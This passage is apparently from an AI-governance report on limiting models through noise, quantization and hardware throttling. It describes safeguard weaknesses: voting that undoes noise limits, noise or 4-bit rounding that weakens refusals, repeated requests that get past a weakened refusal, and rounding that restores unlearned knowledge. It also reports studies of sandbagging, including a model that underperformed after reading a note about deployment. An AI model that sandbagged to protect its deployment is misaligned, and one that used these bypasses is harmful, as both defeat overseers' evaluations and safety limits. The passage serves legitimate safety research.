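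The gain from the whole procedure also grew with model size on Countdown, from 8 points at 0.5 billion weights to 46 at 1.5 billion and 48 at 3 billion. On word problems, the gains were 14, 18 and 7 points. The last gain was probably smaller because the 3-billion-weight model already scored about 80 percent and had less room to improve. Some of that model's improvement was also superficial, since about 60 percent of its newly correct answers were to problems it had already solved but presented in the wrong format.

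Tice and colleagues showed that noise can improve a model that is deliberately underperforming. Gan and Isola doubt that this explains their own results, because their method also worked on the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose public training data and methods show no sign of training to underperform.

### The same gains without noise in the weights

Seven months later, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. Adding noise to just one of the network's blocks produced much of the improvement. They then left the weights unchanged and added noise only to the final token scores. Each voter used its own list of random numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, for all its answers. One voter might therefore be slightly more likely to use "so" and less likely to use "then" throughout the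 test.

They selected the best 50 voters out of 5,000, as before. For comparison, they took a vote among 50 answers sampled from the original model, with no added noise and no selection. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

| Model and test | Original, one answer | Noise in weights | Noise in final scores | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
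| OLMo-3-7B, competition mathematics | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, short programs | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B, types of chemical reaction | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |

The two kinds of noise gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and test, and each was better in three of the remaining six. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from having varied answers, filtering out bad voters and counting votes. They don't rule out useful specialists near the original weights, but the results can be explained without them.

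Selection seems to matter mainly for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers are too unreliable for a plain vote, as in the last row of the table. Even then, some of the chosen copies' apparent quality is luck. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B's best single copy beat the original by 11 points on the practice questions but by only 2.4 points on new ones.

The plain vote may be the most important column for assessing a noise limit, because it requires no access to the weights. On three of the four OLMo tests in the table, a customer who could only send prompts would have got most or all of the improvement by plain voting.

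But the noise in both papers was far too weak to limit what a model can do. On new Countdown questions, randomly chosen noisy copies of OLMo-3-7B scored about 69 percent on average, slightly more than the original's 68 percent, whereas noise strong enough to act as a limit would have to lower the score considerably. These experiments therefore show that voting can raise a working model above its usual score, but not how much it could help a badly damaged one. Stronger noise may also act differently. At a sigma of 0.001, a simple linear approximation correctly predicted 90 percent of the token choices that the noise changed, but at 0.006 it predicted only 25 percent.

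Voting also helps clean models, so a clean model may stay ahead of a noisy one when voting is applied to both. Noise could then still reduce what a user gets from a given amount of compute. But voting could undermine an absolute limit, such as a promise that a released model will solve no more than 30 percent of some set of problems.

### Noise that misleads a vote

Dufour and colleagues also prove a guarantee for voting. Suppose the voters draw their noise independently, there are A possible answers, and the most common answer is more probable than the runner-up by a margin γ. Then K votes return the most common answer with probability at least

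1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

If the right answer has a probability of 30 percent and each of seven wrong answers has 10 percent, the margin is 0.2, and 300 votes are enough to guarantee that the right answer wins with at least 98 percent probability. The guarantee applies to whichever answer a run is most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong.

One of their examples shows how noise can make a wrong answer the most common. The right answer is two tokens, A then B. A scores 0.4 higher than B at the first position and 0.4 lower at the second. If the noise is redrawn at each position, AB is the most common answer, at 36 percent, and a large vote selects it. If each voter keeps the same noise at both positions, a voter whose noise strongly favours one token writes that token twice. AA and BB then have a probability of 40 percent each and AB has 20 percent, so a large vote is almost certain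 to be wrong.

A developer might therefore draw the noise once per answer instead of once per token to resist voting, but this would make the right answer more likely whenever it repeats a choice. For example, if A's score is 0.4 higher at both positions and the right answer is AA, keeping the noise fixed raises the probability of AA from 36 to 60 percent.

### Answering only when the runs agree

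Votes also give a rough measure of confidence. Jerge and Evans ran each question five times at their usual noise level of 0.2, well before the steep part of their curves, and counted how many runs agreed.

Most of the improvement in accuracy again came from voting. On grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0 percent with one ordinary run, 76.4 percent with five runs and no noise, and 78.2 percent with five noisy runs. Raising the noise level to 0.5 reduced the five-run score to 77.8 percent, which was still higher than the score for one run without noise. Ten runs at the original noise level scored 80.2 percent.

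If the system answered only when all five runs agreed, accuracy was much higher, but a large share of the questions went unanswered:

| Model, on word problems | Accuracy with one run | Accuracy when all five agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 94% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62% | 95% | 31% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70% | 93% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 91% | 51% |
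| gpt-oss-20B | 74% | 95% | 53% |

The DeepSeek model gave 496 right answers with one run per question, but only 299 under the unanimity rule. Accepting four matching answers out of five raised the total to 391, with 92 percent accuracy. Requiring agreement helps the user decide which answers to trust, though it doesn't give the model any new ability. This could matter a great deal to someone planning a dangerous project, because acting on a wrong answer might be worse than having no answer.

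On a broad knowledge test, agreement between runs was a much weaker sign of a correct answer for one model, gpt-oss-20B, than for the other four. Its five runs all agreed on 430 of 1,000 questions, but only 39 percent of those answers were right, barely above the 37 percent it scored with a single run. The other four models were right on 77 to 87 percent of the questions on which all their runs agreed. The unusual set-up that gpt-oss-20B needed may explain the difference.

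### Repetition inside the network

A looped language model passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before producing each token, which gives it more computation without more weights. Noise at the start of the loop might fade or grow with each pass.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small models of this kind. Three of them, Parcae, Huginn and Rec-OLMo, receive the prompt again at every pass. The other five, LoopUS and four versions of Ouro, receive it only at the start and then carry it in their activations. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the starting activations and measured its strength relative to the activations' norm, or overall size.

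Under noise fifty times the norm, the models that re-read the prompt changed their wording but gave fluent, relevant answers about as often as they did without it. Huginn, for example, did so on 63 percent of prompts in both cases. The other five models all failed at four times the norm. Between 46 and 89 percent of their answers were broken text, and many of the rest were fluent but unrelated to the prompt, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

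This contrast fits the theoretical point that noise does less damage when a network can go back to an exact copy of its input. But the test was easy for the re-reading models. They start from random activations even in normal use and are trained to reach the same result from any starting point. The noise also entered only once, at the start of the loop, and never touched the prompt, so every later pass could correct its effects. Olszowiec and colleagues did not test noise added at every pass, which is what a developer trying to limit the model would presumably use. Their measures of fluency and relevance also don't show how often the answers were correct.

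With noise at twice the norm, the Ouro models still wrote mostly fluent text, but their safety training became unreliable. Ouro-1.4B refused 25 percent of the requests in a set of safety tests, compared with 73 percent without noise. The researchers read 73 relevant answers to requests that the model had refused without noise. Only 12 did what the harmful request asked, a rate of 4 percent across the 300 prompts. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of the request, 25 began to reason about the request but reached no conclusion, and the remaining 12 were role-play or other text.

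The same noise made the reasoning versions of Ouro refuse more often, with the larger one's refusal rate rising from 21 to 59 percent. Part of this increase may come from how the researchers measured refusals. They searched for refusal phrases near the start of each answer, where these models normally write out their reasoning, and the noise often made the models skip that reasoning. Huginn's refusal rate stayed at 7 percent even under the strongest noise.

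The looped models also show why votes have to come from separate runs. For 3 to 11 percent of the tokens in a prompt, an earlier pass through the loop predicted the next token correctly but the last pass did not. Olszowiec and colleagues tried to recover these predictions by majority vote over the passes, but the vote never beat the best single pass. Each pass starts from the result of the one before, so later passes can easily repeat an early mistake, which then gets several votes.

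### Exact tools

Voting uses more computation on work the model does itself, but ordinary software, which the noise does not affect, can do much of that work instead. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but they excluded outside tools because they wanted to test the language model. MAKER needed more than three million answers for the 20-disk puzzle, while a program of about ten lines, or perhaps 150 tokens, can solve it for any number of disks.

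Suppose noise makes 1 percent of a model's tokens wrong and any wrong token breaks the program. Each attempt then works about 22 percent of the time, and ten independent attempts include at least one working program about 92 percent of the time. The user could write a few more lines of code to check that every move is legal and that the disks end up on the right peg. The noisy model would produce about 1,500 tokens across the ten attempts, and the computer would do the million moves without error.

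Other tools compensate for other kinds of damage. A calculator replaces unreliable arithmetic, and a search engine can supply facts the model no longer recalls. With a test suite or proof checker, a single success among many attempts is enough. A file of notes lets an agent save checked results, so a later mistake doesn't force it to start again.

The model still has to choose the right tool, describe the problem correctly and understand the result, and noise can disrupt each of these steps. Tools also help less when answers can't be tested easily. A compiler can reject a broken program in seconds, but no software can confirm that a two-year business plan will succeed or that a letter will persuade its reader. Voting is also difficult for such work, because two good plans may share almost no sentences.

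## Which abilities noise removes first

Noise would be most useful as a safety measure if it removed dangerous abilities first, harmless ones next, and safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, last.

### Long tasks and rare knowledge

Errors compound over many steps, which gives some reason to hope for this order. Noise that barely affects single steps can ruin a long task such as breaking into a company's network. Heavy rounding also lowered Qwen3-4B's scores far more in competition mathematics than in general knowledge.

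Specialist knowledge may also be lost early. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested rounded versions of models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights on rare English words, checking separately whether each model could use a word in a sentence and define it. After heavy rounding, some models still used words they could no longer define. At 16 bits, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. At roughly 2 bits per weight, it got the meaning wrong but still used the word fluently. If technical terms behave like rare words, a badly damaged model might write fluently about a dangerous subject but get the facts wrong.

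But this damage appeared only with heavy rounding. No model with at least 1 billion weights showed a clear loss in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format. The damage also began with less rounding in smaller models, which are presumably the least dangerous.

Neither pattern separates dangerous abilities from harmless ones. A model that can't finish a hundred-step break-in can't finish a hundred-step audit of a company's accounts either, while a question about a toxin may take only one step. Many dangerous skills also rely on the same weights as useful ones. To find a security hole, a model has to read code, track what each variable contains and think of unusual inputs, whether it will repair the hole or exploit it. Noise in the weights used for this harms both uses. Helm-Burger's noise failed to single out even toxic comments or athletes, though those topics differ much more from their comparison texts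 than attacking a program differs from defending it.

### Refusing and being able

Noise may affect refusal differently from other abilities, because developers usually teach refusal in an extra stage, after a model has learned most of what it knows. Research announced by North Carolina State University suggests that only a few components of a network are responsible for its safety guardrails, and that they differ from the components that make it useful. If so, noise could weaken the guardrails while leaving most of the network's ability intact.

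A harmful request succeeds only if the model complies and is able to do what the user wants. Moderate noise can therefore make a model more dangerous even though it makes it less capable. Suppose a model without noise complies with 5 percent of harmful requests and handles 90 percent of those competently, so that 4.5 percent of requests produce a useful harmful answer. If moderate noise raises compliance to 30 percent and lowers competence to 80 percent, that figure rises to 24 percent. If strong noise raises compliance to 80 percent but cuts competence to 10 percent, the figure is 8 percent.

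In *Noise injection systemically degrades large language model safety guardrails* (2025), Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz added Gaussian noise to models' activations. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27 percent, while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, disturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways and measured both its harmful answers and its general ability. They gave it harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and judged its answers with a classifier made for HarmBench and with Llama Guard 3, which checks whether an answer is unsafe. General ability is the average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks. All figures are percentages, and activation noise is relative to the spread of the activations.

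| Disturbance | General ability | Harmful (HarmBench classifier) | Harmful (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| Weight noise, weakest | 64.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| Weight noise, strongest | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 |
| Activation noise, 8 percent | 60.6 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| Activation noise, 10 percent | 56.9 | 25.7 | 37.3 |
| Activation noise, strongest | 51.8 | 23.3 | 62.7 |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
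| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

Every disturbance made the model less able and more harmful. With 8 percent activation noise, it kept about 90 percent of its general score and gave roughly twice as many harmful answers. At the strongest activation noise, Llama Guard classified still more answers as harmful, but the HarmBench classifier flagged slightly fewer. This may be because the model had mostly stopped refusing but could no longer carry out many of the requests. Noise similarly removed most refusals in the looped model Ouro-1.4B, but few of the new answers did what the request asked.

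Disturbances that reduce ability by similar amounts can reduce safety by different amounts. Rounding the weights to 4 bits and adding the weakest weight noise left almost the same general ability, but the rounded model gave harmful answers to 21 percent of the requests and the noisy one to about 15 percent. A regulator who knew only how much ability a disturbance had removed could not work out the loss of safety.

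When the noise is redrawn on every run, repeating a request makes a weakened refusal easier to get past. A user who wants a correct answer can repeat the question and take a vote among the answers, but a user who wants a forbidden answer may need only one failed refusal. If each new draw of the noise gives a 5 percent chance that a refusal fails, a user who sends the request 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting past it at least once.

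Safety training can prepare a model for disturbances, as noise training does for other abilities. Liu, Wu and colleagues gave the same model 100 more steps of safety training, followed by a short stage that tries random changes to the weights and adjusts them according to how the model responds. The two stages took about 22 minutes in total. The HarmBench classifier then judged 9 percent of answers harmful with 4-bit weights, down from 21 percent, and about 20 percent with 10 percent activation noise, down from 26 percent. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. General ability without any disturbance fell by about 1 point. The training made the model safer at every tested noise level, but the activation noise still roughly tripled the rate of harmful answers, from 7 to 20 percent.

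### How rounding changes refusals

Evidence on current rounding methods is less consistent. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary text stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ. Seven of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ were among these nine.

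Text quality here means coherence and similarity to reference answers, so these results don't show that the models kept their ability to do dangerous work. Still, a developer who checks only ordinary text could release a model that has largely stopped refusing requests. In the Q4_K_M format, by contrast, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) rounded three small models to 4 bits and found that safety behaviour shifted in both directions. When a reply already began compliantly, the rounded Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 24 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for the original. An automatic judge produced these figures, but Kaya's own labels implied a larger increase of about 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Rounding lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak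 prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals, from 45 to 35 percent. The rounded model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no clear change.

Audits of the same model and method can even disagree. Kadadekar found that GPTQ reduced refusals in Llama 3.2 3B by about 21 points, while Kaya found that it reduced compliance with jailbreak prompts by about 5 points. The two studies used different requests and different rounded copies of the model.

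Kaya tested whether the size of the rounding errors or their exact pattern was responsible by building copies of the models with different errors of the same size. Some copies had the same rounding errors in shuffled order, some had Gaussian noise, and one had the sign of every error reversed. For the shuffled and Gaussian copies, the average change in compliance was close to zero. Reversing the errors seemed to reverse the effect, though neither reversal was statistically clear on its own. Halving the errors in Llama-3.2-3B still reduced compliance by 5.8 points, although the model's predictions on harmless text hardly changed.

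When Gaussian noise is used to limit a model, the effect on each noisy copy matters more than the average across copies. In Llama-3.2-3B, three draws of equally strong noise changed compliance with jailbreak prompts by 6.5, 0.3 and 0.8 points. Three draws are too few to estimate the spread reliably, but a developer who releases a model with static noise would evidently have to test the particular draw used. The near-zero average doesn't necessarily contradict the harm that Liu, Wu and colleagues measured, because they used different models and even their weakest weight noise seems to have disturbed predictions more than Kaya's did in Llama.

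Stronger rounding gives a clearer pattern. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded the activations that a model keeps from earlier tokens for its attention layers, and left the weights unchanged. The table shows the percentage of 320 harmful requests that five of the tested models each refused.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
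| DeepSeek-7B | 52 | 51 | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73 | 72 | 73 | 72 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 64 | 65 | 77 | 35 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 34 | 33 | 32 | 18 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 38 | 36 | 38 | 36 | 7 |

Refusal has its own sharp drop, between 3 and 2 bits for most of these models and between 4 and 3 bits for DeepSeek-7B. Llama-3.1-8B refused more requests at 3 bits than at 16, but it no longer refused 12 percent of the requests it had refused at 16 bits, so it had new failures despite the higher average. At 2 bits, some of the responses that were not refusals may have been useless nonsense.

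### When noise raises a score

Noise can also bring out abilities that a model was hiding, which is a worse problem for a limit than removing harmless abilities first. Besides the password-locked models described earlier, Tice and colleagues tested models they had told to answer wrongly. In another set-up, they asked Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, to do its best on a mathematics test. While looking for the test files, the model found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well.

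In every combination of underperforming model and test, the best score with noise was higher than the score without it. The increase ranged from 18 percent to about tenfold. The largest increase, for Phi-3-medium on school science questions, probably overstates the recovered ability. A model that avoids correct answers on a multiple-choice test can score well below chance, so noise that only made it answer at random would raise its score.

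On word problems, where guessing helps little, Llama-3-8B's best noisy score was 80 percent higher than its score without noise. Mistral Large solved about two thirds of 30 problems after reading the note, but two noisy copies solved all 30. The written reasoning of those copies never mentioned the note, while the reasoning produced without noise included the argument that correct answers might endanger the model's deployment. Both copies were the best of many attempts on a small test, so the result shows that recovery is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

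One password-locked model was trained to hide what it knew about the subjects of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Its best score with noise was about three times its score without noise. Guessing may again explain part of the increase, but a regulator who relied on noise to suppress such knowledge could instead expose it.

A forum post, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, describes a smaller replication. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was told to underperform on 350 word problems, with ten draws of noise at five strengths. Only some draws raised the score. Sometimes a little noise lowered the score, but more of the same noise raised it. The model usually underperformed by skipping its reasoning and guessing, and noised copies that did this less often scored higher. In those cases, noise seems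 to have helped mainly by making the model go back to working through the problems.

Whether noise can recover a hidden skill depends on how fragile the skill is. Tice and colleagues warn that noise may work less well on harder tests, where it could destroy the skill before it disrupts the underperformance. They have not shown that noise would bring out a skill as demanding as carrying out a long cyberattack. But in most of their settings the gains did not depend on a lucky draw of random noise, since a single draw, tried at every strength, usually raised the best score beyond anything seen in ordinary models.

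### Suppressed knowledge that returns

Developers sometimes use unlearning to try to remove particular knowledge, such as copyrighted text or personal information, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding the model's weights can undo much of this removal. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

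One experiment tested unlearning on a model trained on the text of the Harry Potter novels. The model was given the beginning of a passage, and its continuation was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the original. With one unlearning method, the score fell from 99.8 to 12.4, then rose to 70.9 after 4-bit rounding. A comparison model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after it. The knowledge that reappeared after rounding must therefore still have been in the unlearned model's weights.

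This happens because careful unlearning changes each weight only slightly. In the earlier example of a weight group, the 4-bit step was 0.071. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.13 to 0.12, both values round to 0.143, and the change disappears. With the 8-bit step of 0.0039, they round to 0.130 and 0.118, so the change remains. A coarsely rounded model can therefore end up close to the rounded version of the model before unlearning. Gaussian noise does not round weights to shared values, so the result may not apply to it.

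Stronger unlearning holds up better after rounding. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to selected parts of the network, which kept the match with the novels at or below about 16 after 4-bit rounding. In one version, however, the model's score on a test of factual questions fell to zero. Two newer methods also held up fairly well. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a match below 1 for books and about 6 for news articles after 4-bit rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports that models that had unlearned the hazardous knowledge in WMDP were about as weak at using it after 8-bit and 4-bit rounding as before, although 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced their general ability. The return of suppressed knowledge is therefore a weakness of particular unlearning methods, and developers can test for it.

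### Aiming the noise

These methods all disturb a network without regard to what its parts do. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) used noise more selectively in *Representation Noising*. They wanted to stop people from restoring harmful abilities by further training models whose weights anyone can download.

This method uses noise as a training target and adds none when the finished model runs. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the training simultaneously aims to make the model worse at predicting harmful text, keep its performance on harmless tasks, and push the activations that harmful text produces towards random noise in every layer. If this succeeds, those activations carry little information about the harmful text, which leaves later training less information to use.

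This is closer to a selective limit than anything random noise has achieved, because the developer labels examples of what to remove. But the protection also depends on those examples, and Rosati and colleagues claim it only for attacks that use the same kind of harmful data as the defence. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) later showed that modest changes to how an attacker trains the model could defeat it. Labelling is also harder for abilities with both good and bad uses, since an example of finding a security hole could be labelled harmful or harmless.

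None of these studies was designed to compare a dangerous skill with a harmless one of the same length and difficulty under the same noise. A tester could do this by having a noisy model look for exploitable security holes in one set of programs and for equally well-hidden ordinary bugs in another. If the security score fell much faster in several models, that would be some evidence that noise selectively removes dangerous skills. The evidence so far suggests only that long and difficult tasks fail first, whether or not they are dangerous, and that refusals often weaken while the model can still give useful answers.

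## Setting, enforcing and checking a noise limit

Helm-Burger wanted developers to add noise on their own servers. The noise could also be built into weights that the public downloads, or into the chips that run the model, and its location determines who can remove it.

### Where the noise sits

Customers of a hosted service can only send prompts, so they can't switch the noise off. The developer or an employee with enough access can, and a thief who copies the clean weights can run them without noise. The developer also has a commercial reason to turn the noise down whenever a competitor offers better answers.

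How much the noise harms honest customers depends on whether they can check the answers. In the earlier example, noise lowered the chance that a program works from 90 to 30 percent. A customer with a good test then needs 3.3 attempts on average instead of 1.1, so a working program costs three times as much. A customer who wants advice on a contract has no such test and gets worse advice. The developer could give vetted customers less noise, but that would make their accounts more attractive to steal.

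A hosted service can also make repeating a prompt less useful by deriving its random numbers from the prompt's text. The same prompt then always gets the same noise, so repeated answers tend to contain the same mistakes. But a customer could get new noise by changing a word.

When a developer releases a model's weights, code that adds fresh noise is useless because users can delete it. The noise has to be in the weights, and the developer has to keep the clean version secret. Anyone who downloads the noisy version can still retrain it. Releasing several copies with different noise would make the noise even easier to remove, since averaging the weights of 100 copies leaves only a tenth of it. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after the release, the developer can't increase the noise in copies already downloaded.

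Noise in the chip would affect every model that runs on it, including a stolen one. The owner could still move the model to another chip, so the limit would hold only where chips without the noise were hard to get. The noise would also cause problems for everyone else who uses the chip. A language model can often work despite a small error in a weighted sum, but a wrong digit can ruin an engineering calculation, and a wrong memory address can crash a program. A designer would therefore probably have to confine the noise to the units that multiply large tables of numbers. Software could then repeat each multiplication and average the results, which would reduce noise that changes each time but slow the computation.

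An inspector would also need to know that the noise is on, because a developer could show the inspector a noisy model and use a clean one itself. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current GPUs give outsiders little information they can trust about the chips' activity, and that a well-resourced owner can modify them. It therefore explores running specially designed calculations on the chip and measuring their timing and memory use. This helps to estimate how heavily a chip is used, but the inspector would need to know whether its arithmetic is noisy.

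### Slowing the hardware instead

A chip can also limit a model by running it more slowly. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) tested this at Princeton University on a simulated A100, an NVIDIA chip for data centres. They restricted different parts of the chip's memory system and measured how much longer typical language-model calculations took.

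They chose four controls, three of which act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's cores share. One shrinks the cache, one delays requests to it, and one limits how often it responds. The fourth, an idea from Malek's undergraduate thesis *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), limits how many sections of each core's own fast memory are accessible at once. The table shows the loss of speed when each resource falls to one eighth of normal or, for the delay, when access takes eight times as long.

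| Control | Loss while reading the prompt | Loss while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower access to the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer responses from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to each core's fast memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80 percent loss of speed means the same work takes five times as long. The two phases respond differently because a chip reads many tokens of a prompt at once, so it reuses data in the cache and can do other work during a delay. When it writes, it produces one token at a time for each request and spends much of its time waiting for data. Slowing both phases heavily would therefore take at least two controls.

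Ma and Forzani rejected a fifth control, which reduced the number of sets in a cache, because deeper cuts didn't always lower performance further. A set is a small group of slots, and part of each memory address determines which set holds the data. The deepest cut slowed prompt reading by 71 percent. But reducing the number of sets also changed which addresses shared a set, and at some settings too many of them competed for the same few slots. Removing slots from every set instead kept the assignment of addresses unchanged and fixed the problem. With noise, such an irregularity is much harder to trace to its cause and remove.

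Throttling also probably disrupts other users less than noise in the chip would. Six programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing slowed down far less than the language model. The main exception was a physics simulation that relied on the same fast memory in each core. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything.

The controls would take effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. A chip could trigger them with something like the switch in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). When this module receives a 64-byte encrypted message from a trusted monitor outside the chip, it stops or slows the computation. It has no software interface through which a model could bypass it.

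Throttling slows a model without changing the quality of its answers, because the arithmetic stays exact. Qwen3-4B needed 21,000 tokens of reasoning for a competition problem. At 100 tokens a second, that would take three and a half minutes. At a fifth of that speed, it would take seventeen and a half minutes and produce the same solution. With injected noise, the model would still finish in three and a half minutes, but its solution would be less likely to be right. Throttling could give defenders more time to react to an agent carrying out a cyberattack, but it would hardly hinder someone with one short question about a toxin.

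Ma and Forzani count speed as part of capability because an operator who can't wait has to switch to a weaker, faster model. But an operator with enough unthrottled chips doesn't have to switch. Even on a throttled chip, the delay to the L2 cache matters less when the chip handles many requests together. In their simulations, this delay was the most effective control for small batches, but the other three became more effective somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens at a time. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the chip.

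For work that a user can check, noise acts much like a throttle. A customer who needs three times as many attempts to get a working program spends more time or money but receives the same program. If the chip also ran at a fifth of its speed, the program would take about fifteen times as long. Noise lowers the quality of what the user gets when nobody can easily check the work, whereas throttling only delays it.

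### How many draws to test

Suppose a hosted service draws new noise for every attempt at a task, and its developer promises that no attempt will score more than 40 points out of 100. Testers make 300 attempts, which average 20 points and reach a maximum of 38. Even if 1 percent of draws allowed a score above 40, the chance of seeing none of them in 300 attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The test therefore only just rules out a rate of 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and a slightly lower rate is still plausible. At such a rate, someone who tries 5,000 draws, as Gan and Isola did, should expect about 50 above the limit.

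| Draws tested, none above the limit | Highest rate still plausible | Expected number above the limit in 5,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.05 |

Suppose the person testers want to stop can make 5,000 draws. To be 95 percent confident that this person has at most a 5 percent chance of getting even one score above the limit, testers need nearly 300,000 draws without a failure, almost 60 times as many. A developer could reduce that number by restricting how often each customer may try, as long as customers can't open new accounts.

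An average score can't replace this kind of test. One service might score close to 30 on every attempt, while another scores 25 on nine attempts out of ten and 75 on the tenth. Both average 30, but a customer of the second service who can recognise a good result will usually have one within ten attempts. More testing makes the estimate of the average more precise, but testers can't tell the two services apart unless they also look at the individual scores.

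Assuming that scores follow a bell curve could save testers effort, but their estimates would then depend on the curve's shape far beyond any score they have seen. For example, if the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 5, a score of 40 is four standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve implies that only about one draw in 32,000 would exceed it. Bit errors, however, produced two separate clusters of scores instead of a bell curve. Noise that occasionally stopped a model from underperforming on purpose could also produce a second cluster, perhaps too rare to show up in 300 attempts.

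When released weights contain static noise, testers can examine the exact copy that the public will get, so they don't have to worry about an unlucky draw by the developer. But people who download the copy can add their own noise and keep the best results, or retrain it to search for better weights directly. Tests with random draws put no upper bound on what such a search will find. Testers would have to retrain the model themselves and combine it with voting and tools, and their result would cover only the methods and budget they used. They would also have to repeat this work for each new model, because models differ so much in how much noise they tolerate.

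### Which measure to cap

Those differences also make sigma a poor unit for a limit. A regulator would have to cap some measure of what the noisy model can do instead. OpenAI and Anthropic recently discussed a measure for pacing AI development, though neither proposed using noise to stay within a limit.

*People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November 2026 OpenAI essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but that a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The essay suggests perplexity as the measure but doesn't set the first limit or name anyone to check compliance.

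The idea of using perplexity as the measure came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. Perplexity measures that prediction directly. It is the exponential of the loss, so a limit would forbid a loss below some value.

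OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose from about 37 to 47 percent. A regulator could not have predicted from those two numbers that models would begin to solve open problems near 0.76.

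Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

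Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity before later training, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall (the 95 percent range is 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which is far from certain, a perplexity cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

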